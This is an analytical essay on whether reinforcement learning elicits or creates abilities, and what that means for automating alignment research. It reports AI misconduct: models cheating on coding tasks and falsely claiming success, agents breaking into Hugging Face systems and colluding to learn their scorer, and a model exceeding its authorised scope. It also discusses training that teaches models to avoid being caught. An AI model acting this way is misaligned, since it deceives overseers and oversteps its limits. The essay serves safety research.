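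If reinforcement learning elicits abilities the base model already has, developers could partly measure this risk in advance. They could give the base model thousands of attempts at short, dangerous tasks and treat the results as a rough limit on what better training might elicit. This would work poorly for long tasks, because a base model that fails repeatedly might still succeed after training.

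### Abilities that follow the rewards

If reinforcement learning creates abilities, the gaps in human text matter less. Developers could train research skills that nobody has written down, as long as they could score the attempts. Anthropic's experiments showed that some alignment research tasks can be scored. Success on those tasks could bring harder ones within reach, so a step that one generation of AI researchers almost never took might be ordinary for the next.

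But capabilities research has more tasks of this kind. As Bowkis and colleagues point out, people who want a more capable model can train it, run a benchmark and adjust the training. Alignment researchers want to know whether a powerful model would cause serious harm if it had the chance, but they can't safely give it that chance. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results mean. Human judgement on such questions can be systematically wrong, and a model trained on people's approval would learn the same errors.

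Some people hope that training on enough checkable tasks will improve a model's judgement everywhere. Models already write well, for example, even though writing has no objective score. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can recognise good writing, so developers can train for it directly. Models' success at writing is therefore weak evidence about tasks that people judge badly.

A developer could instead train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that it learned to design better ones. But if the existing tests didn't measure honesty, the model would only learn to predict the results of flawed tests. To find out whether it had learned more than that, somebody would have to judge its new designs, which people couldn't do reliably in the first place.

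### Whether research ability brings dangerous goals

Byrnes argues that the abilities needed for superintelligence will come with dangerous motives by default. An AI that invents new scientific paradigms can't be choosing its actions at random. He thinks there are two realistic explanations for how it finds the few that work. The AI may imitate skilled people, or it may search for actions that lead to outcomes it wants, which he calls consequentialism.

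Byrnes attributes almost all of current language models' abilities to imitation, citing Yue and colleagues and Karan and Du, and thinks this is why the models aren't ruthless. Reinforcement learning instead favours whatever earns the reward, so training meant to teach a model not to lie can end up teaching it not to get caught. Byrnes says nobody knows how to prevent this reliably.

Byrnes concludes that language models will either keep depending on imitation and never get far beyond human knowledge, or somebody will make them powerful through consequentialism and they will be ruthless by default. This suggests that the plan would get a model that is safe but may be too weak to do the research if reinforcement learning elicits abilities, and one that is capable but unsafe if it creates them. This is an inference, since Byrnes is writing about superintelligence. The plan could still work if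 imitation, once made reliable, is enough for expert-level research.

A commenter replied that people also pursue outcomes, but social instincts keep most of them from being ruthless. A model that begins by imitating people might keep something like those instincts as reinforcement learning makes it more capable. But the commenter thought developers would probably create a ruthless system by accident unless they understood very well what they were doing or got extremely lucky.

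In another discussion, a researcher proposed avoiding reinforcement learning altogether, arguing that a human-level system would inevitably exploit flaws in whatever scored it, except perhaps a proof checker. Developers would instead label examples of good and bad behaviour, train the model on both, and then ask it only for the good kind. Byrnes, who has long argued that powerful AI will require reinforcement learning, answered that nobody can supply examples of truly new work. His argument doesn't rule out an AI that does research by combining known methods, but it does count against one that has to invent a new approach.

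Gillen argues that a system that can do research must already be goal-directed to some extent, however its developers trained it. Research involves obstacles that nobody foresaw, and to get past them a system has to choose actions because of the results they lead to. This argument applies whether reinforcement learning elicits abilities or creates them. Gillen used to think that a language model with little reinforcement learning would have no goals of its own and could therefore be a safe and useful helper, but he now thinks this was a mistake.

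One reader thought that high ability implies only being able to pursue whatever goal the situation calls for, which is much less dangerous than pursuing a fixed goal in every situation. Gillen replied that goals that change with the situation tend not to last. For example, somebody who abandons their work whenever they see ice cream gets less done, notices this and tries to change. Long research projects would give an AI a similar reason to make its goals consistent, though he said it was unclear how strong this pressure would be. If he is right, the limited, short-term tasks Carlsmith suggests would help by weakening the pressure, but they might also rule out some of the research the plan needs.

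Another reader argued that dangers at superhuman level may not matter if people can first use human-level AI to do a lot of safety research. The reader cited a forecast that the developer of a leading model in 2030 could get 1.8 million years of human work done in 2.4 months. Gillen doubted this would be enough. He expected human-level AI to be about as useful as a large group of new researchers given a year to "solve alignment properly", after which everybody would ask for a smarter model.

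### Judging the work

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could badly mislead people even if no AI is scheming. Training rewards work that reviewers approve of, so the remaining errors will be the ones reviewers tend to miss. This would happen even if reinforcement learning only elicits existing abilities, because training could select the most persuasive of the base model's mistakes. Current models already claim success they haven't achieved. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing the task in 29% of samples.

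Some of the other problems they list would probably be worse if reinforcement learning creates new abilities, although they don't make this comparison. AIs doing research may make mistakes that no person would. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Later systems might use concepts that people can't follow. If training has only made human-like steps more reliable, reviewers have a better chance of following each step, though a very long argument could still be too hard for them to follow.

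Individually sound papers can still mislead people if they share an assumption. Suppose a new model has a 50% chance of being a schemer, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the model is not a schemer. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose that, after reading them, we still think there is a 10% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption and so provide no evidence about scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 5%. Whether reinforcement learning elicited or created their abilities, copies of one AI researcher are especially likely to share assumptions because they have the same parameters and training.

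### Creation in some work and elicitation in the rest

Reinforcement learning may create new abilities where a program can check the work and only elicit existing ones elsewhere. The experiments so far fit this mixed account at least as well as they fit creation alone or elicitation alone. Zhang and colleagues found their clearest evidence that reinforcement learning creates abilities on problems with automatic checks, and agents have improved much more at research engineering than at research judgement. But this explanation for the gap is an inference, because nobody has compared the agents with their base models.

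In the mixed case, AI systems could become superhuman at coding, mathematics and improving scores while their judgement about what to study stayed at or below human level. This could suit the early part of the plan, with people choosing the questions and AI doing the experiments. One of Gillen's critics suggested that automated researchers could also turn conceptual ideas into mathematical proofs or small experiments, so that more of the work could be checked automatically. But the proof or experiment might leave out the important part of the idea, and somebody would still have to judge whether it had.

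Capabilities research would probably speed up more than alignment research. Suppose, for illustration, that a program can check 95% of the work in capabilities research and 80% of the work in alignment, and that AI does the checkable part 100 times as fast. If the rest takes as long as before, capabilities research becomes about 17 times faster and alignment research about five times faster. In the earlier example, the time to build a new generation would fall from 12 months to about three weeks, and the time to make it safe would fall from 18 months to just under four. The developer would then have to hold back each generation for about three months instead of six, but that wait would be about four times as long as the generation took to build, up from half as long. Competitors could build several more generations during each wait.

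Checkable and uncheckable work are also hard to separate. Bowkis and colleagues note that even an automated search for bad behaviour involves choosing which behaviours to look for and how to interpret the results. An agent that is superhuman at raising a score but has ordinary judgement may find flaws in the score faster than people can correct them.

A model's motives might also be mixed. It could behave like a decent human character in conversation but, during long coding tasks, follow habits that earned rewards in training. Conversational tests would then reveal little about how it does research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which covers the work on ten alignment failures, states that nobody tested whether the agents' improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. If motives were mixed, developers would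 have strong reasons to do that kind of training.

### The incidents of 2026

Two events in 2026 showed that developers could not always keep reinforcement-trained agents within the limits they set. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents had worked together, apparently to learn how the evaluation scored them. In September, OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

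If training had taught the agents to pursue rewards by any available means, as Byrnes fears, we would expect them to take an interest in the scorer. But human text also contains many accounts of hacking, cheating and teamwork, so training could have elicited these behaviors rather than created them. The evaluation also called for hacking skills. To tell which explanation is right, OpenAI would have to test the base model, or versions with different amounts of reinforcement learning, in the same situation.

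The incidents weaken the assumption that AI systems that learned mostly from people will be safe to use for research. They don't show that the agents had a lasting goal or would sabotage alignment research. An agent that breaks rules to get a better score needs close supervision, but it may still produce useful work when people can check the results.

### Which requirements depend on the answer

The table compares the four requirements. The last column shows how much of each comparison comes from the sources and how much is inference.

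| Requirement | If reinforcement learning elicits | If it creates | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good enough at research | Limited by what text shows about how people do research | Limited by what developers can score | Mostly inference |
| Safe to rely on | Motives closer to human characters | More room for motives unlike any character's | Marks and colleagues; Gillen's argument implies less difference |
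| People can judge the work | More familiar steps, but errors that reviewers miss | The same errors, and some less familiar ones | Inference from Bowkis and colleagues |
| Enough time | Slower progress, with possible jumps | Faster progress, mainly where scores exist | Inference from Nesov and Kwa |

Research ability has much the same gap whether reinforcement learning elicits skills or creates them. A model limited to what it learned in pretraining may never sample a new idea about alignment, and even if reinforcement learning can create new skills, it can't reward an idea that nobody knows how to check. Agents are already useful for engineering and well-defined experiments, whatever the source of their skill.

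Whether reinforcement learning elicits what a model learned in pretraining or creates something new probably matters most for safety. If the model's motives come mainly from personas, researchers know roughly what to look for and can use human text to help find it. If reinforcement learning creates new goals, those methods may miss them. Developers could test this by training one base model with increasing amounts of reinforcement learning and checking whether its persona features still predict its behavior on long tasks. If Gillen is right that research ability requires goals however a model acquires that ability, the difference for safety shrinks, and the answer would probably matter most for the time available.

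While AI remains near human level, whether reinforcement learning elicits abilities or creates them hardly affects how well people can judge an AI researcher's work. People lack a safe way to observe whether a powerful system is aligned, however the AI researcher learned to do its job. The answer would matter more once AI researchers' arguments went beyond what experts can follow. Until then, a developer can work on better ways to check research without first settling the question.
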